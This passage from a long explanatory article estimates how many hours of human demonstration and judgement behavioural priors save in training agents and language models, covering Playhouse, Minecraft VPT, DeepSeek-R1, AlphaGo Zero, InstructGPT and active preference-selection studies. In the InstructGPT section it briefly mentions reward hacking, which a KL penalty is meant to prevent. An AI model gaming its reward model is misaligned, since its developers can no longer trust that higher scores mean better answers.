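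In the main Playhouse experiment, the agent nonetheless improved substantially with a single reward model. The predicted reward rose throughout training, and people agreed that the agent had become better. Continued cloning probably helped by keeping the agent's behaviour close to human behaviour, which was also covered by the marks used to train the reward model. If so, a behavioural prior can also save judging time by delaying the need for new judgements, a benefit not included in the 2020 argument. This is a guess, because the team didn't train an agent without continued cloning for comparison.

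The team tested repeated annotation on one task, building towers. People asked the cloned agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, and raters marked the recordings. An agent trained on the resulting reward model then took part in another 66,000 episodes, which raters also marked. The team updated the reward model with both sets of marks and trained a second agent on it. Each new agent built towers better than the one before, and the second scored higher than people did.

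If these episodes also lasted five minutes, the two rounds took about 10,100 hours of live play, plus the marking, for a single type of request. Learning to clear a surface had taken one hour of demonstrations. The two tasks may differ in difficulty, and the tower agents were aiming for better-than-human performance, which imitation alone may not reach. The team also didn't test how many episodes each round needed, so far fewer might have been enough. Even so, the contrast suggests that refining an agent with human judgement can take a lot of people's time.

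### The missing comparison with an untrained agent

In total, raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 30,400 hours of footage. The table sets this beside the demonstrations.

| Human work | Amount | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Playroom demonstrations, 2020 | 610,608 episodes, two players | 18,700 |
| Playhouse demonstrations, 2021 | 310,075 episodes, two players | 51,700 |
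| Playing the episodes that raters marked, 2022 | 364,690 episodes, at least one player | at least 30,400 |
| Marking those episodes, 2022 | 5,104,000 marks | 36,500 if watched at normal speed |

The last figure assumes that raters watched every episode in full, with an average of 1.2 raters per episode. They could skip through the recordings, so the real total was probably lower, but *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* doesn't give it. At four times normal speed, marking would have taken about 9,100 hours. Some of the marked episodes were between two people and may also appear among the demonstrations, so adding the rows together could count some episodes twice.

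Raters marked only part of what the team collected. The technology news site The Decoder reported DeepMind's figure of 25 years of real-time interactions between agents and hundreds of people. If this counts playing time, it equals 219,000 hours, about seven times the footage that raters marked. By any of these estimates, the evaluation stage took tens of thousands of person-hours, even though it began with an agent that already succeeded most of the time.

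The group did not train an agent from scratch on human judgements in any of the three papers, so it never measured the saving in human judgement that it had predicted from imitating people first. The 2022 experiments compared an agent trained only by imitation with one that was then trained further on human judgements, so they show only what the judgements add after imitation.

The break-even formula can at least show how large the saving might be. Suppose an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, an attempt takes 39 seconds (the average time per instruction in the Playhouse), and the prior raises the success rate to 70%. The prior then saves nearly 11 hours of watching per success, so recovering the 51,700 person-hours spent on demonstrations takes about 4,800 successes. If the untrained agent succeeds once in 100 attempts, recovering them takes about 49,000 successes. The marked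 episodes probably contained more than a million instructions, so both numbers are small compared with the amount of feedback the team used.

This calculation supports the team's decision, but it depends on a guess about the untrained agent and counts only complete successes. The team's raters also gave credit for entering the right room or picking up the right object. An untrained agent would do these things more often than it would complete a request, so it might learn from far fewer hours of marking than the calculation implies. The calculation also leaves out the option of spending the evaluation hours on more demonstrations, which the team's 2021 results suggested would have improved the clone.

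A simplified task in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, putting a named object on a bed, was the closest the group came to the missing test. They had 40,498 recordings of people succeeding at it. An agent trained from scratch on the discriminator's reward alone never improved on its random behaviour, while one trained on the same reward plus cloning did reasonably well. This is evidence that a prior can get reward training started. But the reward measured how closely the agent resembled a person, and a discriminator can easily distinguish random behaviour from human behaviour without giving useful credit for a small step towards the right object. A human rater could have given that credit. Having raters mark an untrained agent's attempts at this one task would have tested the 2020 argument directly, with a fraction of the effort of the full programme.

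## Minecraft and mathematics: what a human prior changes when the reward is automatic

The DeepMind group never compared its Playhouse agents with one trained from scratch on the same reward. Researchers at OpenAI made this kind of comparison in the video game Minecraft, where a program can check what a player has collected and give the reward. Failed attempts then use computing time but no human time, so the comparison shows what a behavioural prior changes even when no person has to judge the attempts.

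In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gave an agent ten minutes in a new Minecraft world to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent has to chop wood, build a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone with it, make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and finally dig up diamonds. It sees the same picture as a human player and operates the mouse and keyboard 20 times per second. A skilled person usually needs more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make the pickaxe.

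### Labelling videos that people had already made

People have posted a huge amount of Minecraft footage online, but a video doesn't show which keys the player pressed, and behavioural cloning needs the actions. The team therefore paid contractors $20 an hour to play the game while software recorded the screen and the controls. The team used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that works out the player's actions from video.

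Identifying a key press from a recording is much easier than cloning, because the network can use the frames that follow. If the view rises and drops again, the player pressed the jump key. A clone has to predict the jump beforehand, which means inferring what the player wants. Trained on the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone. It correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings it hadn't trained on.

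The team then collected about 270,000 hours of online video. A filter removed footage from other game modes and footage with logos or other overlays, leaving about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled every remaining frame with an action, and the team trained a policy on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

The clone could chop down trees, swim and hunt animals, but it made a crafting table only about once in five hours of play, while the contractors made more than five per hour. Further cloning on a 3,000-hour subset, taken from the opening minutes of videos in which players started a new world, produced the early-game model. This model made crafting tables 2.5 times as often as the original clone.

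### The same reward with and without a prior

During reward training, a program rewarded the agent for each item on the way to the pickaxe, with more for later items. Each run lasted about six days and covered roughly 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or 27 years of play.

| Starting point | Reward reached | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | almost none | occasional sticks, no reliable supply of logs |
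| Clone of all the videos | about 13 | iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | 25 | diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game model, free to drift from the prior | at most 4 | crafting table |

The agent that started from scratch failed to get the first item, a log. This takes 60 consecutive steps of holding down the attack button while facing a tree. An agent that pressed the button at random half the time would need more than three billion years, on average, to do this once. The program gave partial credit for every item, but the agent never earned any, so it had no reward to learn from.

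This doesn't prove that human judges would have failed too. A person could have rewarded the agent for facing a tree or for holding the button a little longer, much as contractors rewarded an Enduro agent for getting closer to other cars. The controls also made the task harder than necessary. If one command had meant "attack until the block breaks", a random agent could have collected logs. The team chose the ordinary human interface because it matched the videos. Earlier Minecraft agents that found diamonds all used simplified controls, and they succeeded in about 0.1% of 15-minute attempts.

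With the early-game model as a prior, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes and found diamonds in 15%. People were still better at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe in 12% of episodes, compared with the agent's 2.5%.

The model cloned from all the videos got stuck at smelting iron. Baker and colleagues suggest that it was too unlikely to smelt anything even when it had the materials, which is the same problem as with logs, but later in the sequence.

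### The penalty for leaving the prior

During reward training, the team also penalised the agent for drifting away from the clone it had started as:

penalty = ρ × Σₐ π₀(a|s) × log [π₀(a|s) / π(a|s)]

Here π₀(a|s) is the probability that the original clone takes action a in situation s, π(a|s) is the agent's current probability, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the clone uses a furnace 10% of the time in some situation. The sum is 0.14 if the agent's probability of doing so falls to 1%, and 0.37 if it falls to 0.1%. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the agent can't entirely give up anything the clone sometimes does.

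Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent collected only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items the early-game model could already get. This probably happened because the agent practised chopping wood long before it had any iron, and meanwhile lost skills that had not yet earned any reward, such as making a pickaxe. A poor learning rate is probably not the cause, since the team tried five and reported the best, but each result comes from a single run.

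In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, a permanent penalty pulled the Enduro agent back towards mediocre driving, while phasing it out hurt performance on Montezuma's Revenge. The Minecraft team weakened its penalty gradually, from a strength of 0.2 to about 0.03, by reducing it 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training. The agent therefore kept its unused skills for most of training but could still learn to play differently from the people in the videos.

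Before reinforcement learning, the best-performing clone was one trained on 420 hours of contractors building simple houses. It made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original clone, and also made stone tools. In preliminary runs it learned faster than the early-game model at first, but after 800,000 episodes the early-game model was ahead and more likely to smelt iron. The house builders had used only basic materials, so their recordings probably contained less of what the agent needed later.

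### What a demonstration then costs

The 1,962 hours of contractor recordings cost about $40,000 and made it possible to label the actions in 70,000 hours of video. That is 57 cents per hour of usable demonstrations, compared with $20 per hour recorded directly. Having contractors record all 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million and taken 34 years of full-time work.

The price could probably be lower still. The team trained inverse dynamics models on less data and used them to label the early-game videos, and clones trained on those labels hardly improved beyond 100 hours of contractor play. The team therefore estimated that $2,000 worth of recordings, or about three cents per hour of video, would have been enough for most of its results. This is an extrapolation from a smaller dataset, and the published agent used the full 1,962 hours.

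These prices leave out much of the human effort. The team spent about $160,000 on contractors, including for recordings it never used and others that only measured how fast people play. Nine researchers worked on the project full time for more than six months. That is over 9,000 person-hours, several times the hours contractors spent on the training recordings. The method can serve other projects, so it would be unfair to count all of that time as effort spent on making a pickaxe.

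In the break-even calculation, the time spent on demonstrations drops from tens of thousands of hours to about two thousand, or possibly one hundred, so almost any saving in judging time would make up for it. But the drop is possible only where people have already recorded the behaviour and a network can infer their actions from the video. The videos also seldom come with instructions. The Playhouse recordings took 51,700 person-hours partly because they paired every action with a request, and the resulting agent could do what people asked. The main Minecraft agents could not take requests, and in preliminary tests, adding the players' spoken commentary made a clone only weakly steerable.

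### Worked examples in mathematics

A program can also give the reward in mathematics, by comparing the model's final answer with a known one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained two language models this way, and trained only one of them on worked examples first. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) describes both models.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from general training on text to reward training. It wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer earned one reward for a correct result and another, with equal weight, for using the required format. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked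 its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how to do so at this stage.

R1-Zero had no demonstrations after its general training, but its base model had already learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues say that these included a great deal of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, and that this enables the model to produce plausible candidate solutions. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

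This prior gave the model a starting score of 15.6%. At that success rate, a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer 93% of the time. An untrained network producing random tokens would essentially never write a correct solution.

Automatic checking mattered just as much. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each. A person would have needed about seven years of full-time work to check them at ten seconds each. The reward still depended on some human labour, because people had written many of the exam questions and reference answers.

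### What the examples changed

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began training DeepSeek-R1 with a few thousand worked examples. R1-Zero wrote the solutions, rather than human mathematicians. A program kept the correct and readable ones, annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, another model imitated the rewriting, and people checked the results. If there were 5,000 examples and each took ten minutes of human work, they would take about 830 hours in total.

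R1 then went through reward training, a new round of imitation, and more reward training. The imitation round used about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which were correct answers from the model produced by the previous stage.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad (CNMO) 2024 | Programming contest rating | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reward training only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1444 | 46.6% |
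| R1 after the first worked examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1534 | 71.7% |
| R1 after its first reward training | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1687 | 72.0% |
| R1 after 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1746 | 78.1% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2029 | 83.3% |

The first examples made the model far better at following instructions, but left its mathematics well behind that of R1-Zero, which had seen no examples. Reward training closed most of that gap on the AIME, but the finished R1 was still nine points behind on the Chinese olympiad. It was much better than R1-Zero at programming. The examples were therefore not needed for learning to solve mathematics problems, and helped mainly with how the model presented its work.

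The company had skipped worked examples for R1-Zero because it suspected that human reasoning habits would limit what the model could discover. The scores are consistent with that suspicion but don't confirm it. Guo and colleagues attribute the early drop to the small number of examples. R1 was also rewarded for sticking to one language, and that reward slightly reduced performance in a separate test.

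Demonstrations were far more useful to smaller models. DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-parameter model more than 10,000 steps of reward training, and it reached 47.0% on the AIME. A copy trained instead to imitate the 800,000 examples reached 72.6% with no reward training. Those examples came from another AI model, so most of the human time behind them had already been spent on R1. DeepSeek's early attempts at reward training with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME. A later 7-billion-parameter model did improve, to 22.3%, so whether reward training works doesn't depend on size alone.

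### Does the prior limit what reward training can find?

If reward training can only reinforce behaviour that a model already produces, then the prior also sets a ceiling. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p,

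pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The reward-trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its reward-trained version.

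Reward training can raise a model's average success rate while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After reward training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5.5% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the easier one and would have a 92% chance of solving the harder one, while the trained model would still solve only the easier one.

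Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning for 25 very hard problems that it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could have produced them. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, raised the number of problems a model could solve with many attempts.

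Keeping the model close to its starting point did not prevent the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty for drifting, single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply. This looks like the opposite of the Minecraft result. One possible reason is that the usual penalty for language models swaps the two policies in the formula. That version penalizes the model for doing things the original wouldn't, but only very slightly for giving up something the original did occasionally. In the furnace example, the penalty for giving up the furnace altogether would be only 0.11.

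Even if reward training adds no new abilities, it can save a lot of human time. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. A program can do that immediately, but a person who needed a minute per answer would take over four hours to check all 256.

The experiments also used open models from early 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers left open whether much longer training or interaction over many turns would change the outcome. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. A curriculum orders the training tasks so that what a model learns on some of them prepares it for others. Suppose a problem requires two skills and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time.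 It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts have only a 2.5% chance of including a solution. If training on separate exercises raises each skill to 90%, the model solves the problem 81% of the time.

Similarly, the original Minecraft clone did not get beyond the crafting table in 2,500 hour-long episodes, but after further cloning and reward training the agent made diamond pickaxes. Repeated sampling from the clone would have suggested that this was impossible. The agent was rewarded for each item, so it could learn to do one step reliably before it had to find the next. The individual steps came from people, since the videos showed players smelting iron, but no clone put them together.

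### How much the prior has to cover

Coverage, the probability that a model gives to good responses, can explain both results. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proposes that general training prepares a model for later training mainly by giving good responses a non-negligible probability. If that probability is c, the model needs about 3/c attempts for a 95% chance of producing at least one good response, which is 300 attempts when c is 1% and three million when c is one in a million.

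Two models can have the same cross-entropy, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, but different coverage. Suppose one model gives the good answers to two problems a probability of 1% each, and another gives them 50% and 0.02%. Both average 6.6 bits of cross-entropy on these answers. With 256 attempts per problem, the first model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the second is almost certain to solve one and has a 5% chance of solving the other. This may be why the Minecraft team found prediction accuracy such an unreliable guide to how well a clone would do in the game, and why the house-building clone was a worse starting point than its early performance suggested.

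Recent experiments support the theory in cases where the reward comes only at the end. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training models to produce a particular quotation. The starting versions differed in how likely they were to produce it, and those that almost never did learned nothing. Training on one AIME problem stalled for the same reason. The model rarely wrote the complete chain of reasoning, so it almost never earned a reward.

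*Primitives and Paths* (2026) also cites experiments from 2025 in which researchers controlled the texts used in a model's general training. Across several learning algorithms and model sizes, reward training tended to concentrate on patterns of behaviour from that earlier stage, and changing the mix of texts changed which patterns it reinforced. The prior thus influences both whether a model finds a solution and which one it finds.

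The prior does not strictly limit what the agent can learn. If only a complete answer earns reward, the prior has to cover the complete answer, but if each step earns credit, it only has to cover the next step from wherever the agent has got to. In the toy task with the cup, rewarding each step reduced the attempts needed from 1,000 to 30. An agent can therefore start from a much weaker prior when a human judge recognises partial progress than when a program checks only the final answer, although each human judgement takes longer.

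### Why Go needed no human games

Yue and colleagues contrast their language models with game-playing systems that discovered their own strategies. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had learned from records of human games and then defeated one of the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, played only against itself, and beat that earlier version 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games alone. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

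Several features of Go made this possible. The rules fit in a short program that can also identify the winner of every finished game, so a computer can play and score millions of games without anyone watching. A player has at most 362 options per turn, few enough for AlphaGo Zero to search through likely continuations. The search finds a better move than the network would have picked alone, and the network is then trained on that move. DeepSeek tried a similar search for R1 but abandoned it. Text branches into far more possibilities than a board game, and the company could not train a network to judge half-finished solutions well enough to guide the search.

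For a beginner, the most important feature of self-play is an equally skilled opponent. A random player facing a copy of itself wins about half its games, so each result can carry close to one bit of information from the start. The copy improves with the player, which keeps the success rate near one half. In Minecraft and mathematics, the difficulty doesn't adjust to the learner's skill. A tree is no easier to chop down for an agent that has never managed it, and an exam question is no easier for a weak model.

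Human comparisons between two clips of the same agent also have some of this balance, but a judge may find neither clip better, while a game of Go always has a winner.

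## Language models: a prior learned from text, and how many human labels remain

People have to judge a chatbot's answers, or train a network to do it, because no program can decide whether advice is good the way a short program can determine who won a game of Go. Chatbot developers settled on the order that the DeepMind group had recommended. The model learns from human writing, then imitates example answers, and only then do people judge what it writes. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) calls this the standard pipeline and credits it with much of the success of ChatGPT and its forerunner, InstructGPT.

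### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. GPT-3 could write stories, but it didn't reliably do so on request. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story requests, a reasonable guess at how a web page of writing exercises might continue.

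The team hired about 40 contractors, whom it chose with a screening test, and used their work in three stages.

| Stage | Training prompts | What people did for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | wrote a good answer |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | ranked four to nine of the models' answers |
| Reward training | 31,144 | nothing, because a reward model scored the answers |

At first the contractors had to write most of the prompts too, because GPT-3's customers rarely phrased theirs as instructions. OpenAI then let customers try early versions trained only on demonstrations. Those customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the comparisons and all of the prompts for reward training. Once OpenAI's model was good enough to use, people sent it requests without being paid, whereas DeepMind had to pay players to think up every instruction in its playhouse. The break-even formula leaves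 out this benefit of early demonstrations.

Ranking was a quick way to collect comparisons. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,207 rankings contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Much of the information in these pairs overlaps. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking of them carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, memorising its training data and predicting new judgements poorly. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking together solved the problem.

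The judgements were also noisy. Two contractors agreed on 73% of comparisons. If they share an order of preference and depart from it independently, each does so about 16% of the time, and a comparison gives at most 0.36 bits of information. That is about half the 0.71 bits from a video comparison with a 5% error rate.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They ranked a model trained only on the demonstrations above GPT-3 with examples in its prompt but below the finished InstructGPT, so training on human judgments improved the model beyond what imitation had achieved. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had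 similar preferences.

More demonstrations would not necessarily have helped. The team also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each, and both models did slightly worse than the one trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Most of the public examples were tasks a program can score easily, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

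Ouyang and colleagues report how many prompts they used but not how many hours the labelling took. If a demonstration took five minutes and a ranking took ten, the training data took about 6,600 person-hours, five-sixths of them spent on ranking. These times are guesses, although the demonstrations were short. The median demonstration was 18 tokens long for prompts that contractors wrote. Even if the true total were several times higher, it would be less than the 51,700 person-hours that DeepMind's players spent on the Playhouse demonstrations alone.

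### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

During reward training, InstructGPT's reward for an answer y to a prompt x was

r(x,y) − β × log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x,y) is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model trained only on demonstrations. The second term is the KL penalty. Suppose π₀ gives an answer with probability 1% and training has raised this to 10%. With β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.02 × log 10, or about 0.05 points, each time the model gives that answer. Averaged over the model's answers, the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀), which has the two policies in the opposite order from the Minecraft version.

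Keeping the model's answers close to those of models trained on demonstrations is meant to prevent reward hacking. Most of the comparisons involved answers from models trained this way, so the reward model's scores are most trustworthy for similar answers. Staying close to them also delays the need for new labels, much as continued cloning probably did for the Playhouse agents.

Li and Yan give the policy that earns the most under this penalty:

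π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the starting model gives the better one 10% of the time. If its score is one point higher and β is 0.5, the formula multiplies its odds by 7.4 and its probability rises to 45%. Li and Yan report that the best values for InstructGPT were between 0.01 and 0.02. At β = 0.02, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by e⁵⁰, which makes the better answer practically certain.

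In theory, a penalty this weak lets the model move to almost any answer with a clearly higher score, provided the starting model gave that answer some probability. In practice, the model would probably never write an answer that started at one in a trillion, so that answer would never be scored. The model therefore needs a good prior mainly for exploration, and the penalty is only a small part of the reason.

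Even with the penalty, reward training made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Strengthening the penalty reduced the reward and never fully restored the lost abilities. Continuing to train on some of GPT-3's original training text worked better, though a few losses remained.

### The human time in the text

People wrote GPT-3's training text for other purposes, so the hours they spent writing it don't appear in any training budget. If they did, they would be by far the largest item. DeepSeek's base model, for example, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 1,000 words an hour, writing that much would take 11 billion hours, or more than five million years of full-time work. This overstates the human effort, since the web contains many copies and some machine-written pages, but no plausible correction would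 reduce it to an amount of work a company could afford.

These hours are already spent, so a developer deciding what to do next can rightly leave them out. But leaving them out is misleading when estimating how much human behaviour a model needs before judging becomes worthwhile. InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations mostly taught it which of its existing abilities a request called for, not English, facts or how to construct a story. The finished model followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in the contractors' data.

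The InstructGPT experiments don't show whether demonstrations reduce the time people spend judging outputs, because Ouyang and colleagues used reward training only on models that had already learned from demonstrations. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without written demonstrations, but a program rather than people supplied its rewards.

### Choosing which answers to compare

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how few comparisons are needed once a model has a good prior. The experiments started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on text and example answers. The baseline was offline training, in which the judge compares only answers from the starting model, and the reward model and policy then train on the results. This is close to how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Because the judge never sees what the improved model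 does, offline training has the same weakness that Christiano and colleagues found when all the judging happened early in training.

The new method instead updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt:

1. The current language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. The reward model predicts which answer in each pair the judge will prefer. It has 100 small additional networks, which start out different and make their own predictions.
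3. The judge sees the pair on which these predictions vary most.

The variation among the networks' predictions helps distinguish a lack of knowledge from a pair of answers that are about equally good. Suppose half of the networks give the first answer a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, and the judge's choice provides 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the average is the same, but the choice provides no information about which network is right. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The method's least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and its most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

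Frequent updating caused earlier methods of this kind to suddenly get much worse after some number of batches. The language model learns from a signal equal to the predicted chance that an answer wins, minus one half, so an answer with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and the other answer gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every signal. With a constant of 0.05, the signals would be +0.25 and −0.15. This prevented the collapse, possibly because it made the model less likely to shift from familiar answers to untested ones.

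The new method matched offline training on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. Annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 took 10 seconds to five minutes per pair. At that rate, 180,000 fewer comparisons would save between 500 and 15,000 person-hours.

The saving in rater time would probably be smaller than the reduction in the number of labels. A person can dismiss two nearly identical answers in seconds but has to read carefully when they differ in substance, and the method selects pairs that differ. Raters might also have to wait for the model to update after each batch of 64, unless they had other work to do. Neither problem shows up in the experiment, because the judge was a reward model trained on real human feedback and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model. It chose between answers at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, which the method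 also uses to interpret choices. People's choices may not fit the formula as well. The same simulated judge also evaluated the finished models.

Asghari and colleagues also projected that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with offline training, a 1,000-fold gain. They extrapolated this from fitted curves, and a billion comparisons is 5,000 times the number of training prompts, which was 200,000. The projection depends heavily on the shape of those curves. The measured gain, at least with this judge, was tenfold at 20,000 comparisons. For it to reach 1,000-fold at a million, the number of comparisons offline training needs must grow roughly as the new method's number raised to the power of 2.2. If the exponent were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230-fold.

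### What came from the prior and what came from the questions

Both methods started with the same Gemma model, so the prior can't explain the tenfold difference between them. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updated after every 64 comparisons but picked two of the 16 answers at random. This version still did much better than offline training, and choosing informative pairs improved results further. The tenfold figure includes both gains and the benefit of the constant that prevented collapse.

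Every run began from the fine-tuned model, so the experiment does not measure how much the prior contributed. Still, the method clearly depends on the prior. If an untrained network wrote 16 strings of random characters, no selection rule could find an informative pair among the 120 possible pairs. The reward model also starts as a copy of the language model, with only its final layers set to random values. It can therefore apply one judgement to many differently worded answers without first learning what the words mean.

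*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) gives more direct evidence of what a prior contributes. The method uses a small set of human labels to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and the probe then labels the remaining pairs. Four human annotators compared the resulting models with models trained on 50,000 original labels, a hundred times as much annotation. They preferred the model trained on the probe's labels under one training algorithm and the model trained on the original labels under another. The test was small, with 250 comparisons for each pair of models, but it suggests that a language model already represents much of what people care about in an answer, so relatively few labels are enough to find it.

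A strong prior may also reduce the benefit of choosing carefully which pairs of answers to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random pairs on models of up to seven billion parameters, using AI judges. Active selection did not consistently increase how often the judges preferred the trained model, and it made each round of training take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a well-prepared model's answers are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to teach it a lot. Active selection did help one two-billion-parameter model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

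These results conflict less than they appear to. Oh and colleagues' random baseline used fresh answers from the current model, so it had one of the advantages that Asghari and colleagues' method had over offline training. Oh and colleagues selected prompts on which the model's answers were unpredictable, then pairs for which the model's own implied preference was strongest, whereas Asghari and colleagues looked for disagreement between predictions. Oh and colleagues also trained the language model directly on the chosen pairs, without a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried that too but could not make it competitive.

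### An informative pair depends on its use

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of answers from 30 language models, again with an AI judge. Two new rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. A model trained directly on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. Choosing the most uncertain pairs improved the model only about a third as much as choosing at random.

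This makes sense for direct training, where the model learns to write more like the preferred answer and less like the other. It learns more from a good answer paired with a bad one than from two excellent answers, even if nobody knows which of the two is better. A reward model has to score answers that no one has compared, so it needs a wider range of pairs. Choosing pairs at random or by uncertainty worked about equally well for training reward models, and the new rules needed around 40,000 pairs to match the benchmark scores achieved with the complete dataset and no active selection.

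In the main comparison, the highest average score for a directly trained model came from a rule that did not use the judge. The rule paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and always treated the larger model's answer as better. This resembles the automatic labels in the Atari experiments, which always ranked the demonstrator above the agent. However, the rule worked poorly for training a reward model and did much worse with other training algorithms.

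Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead recommend, on theoretical grounds, concentrating on pairs whose winner is still in doubt. One of their examples has d unrelated comparisons, all easy except one, in which the winner leads by only ε. To identify every winner, a rule that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and a lead of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. But identifying every winner may not be worth the effort if the two answers in a close pair are almost equally good. Zhao and Jun also leave open how improvements in a reward model carry over to the language model it is used to train.

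A badly designed rule can be worse than none. Li and Yan give an example with one good answer and two equally bad ones. Under the rule they criticise, uncertainty about how either bad answer compares with the good one makes the model give the bad answers more often. The judge then mostly compares the two bad answers with each other, which never resolves that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that training has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck like this for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

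### What an hour of feedback costs

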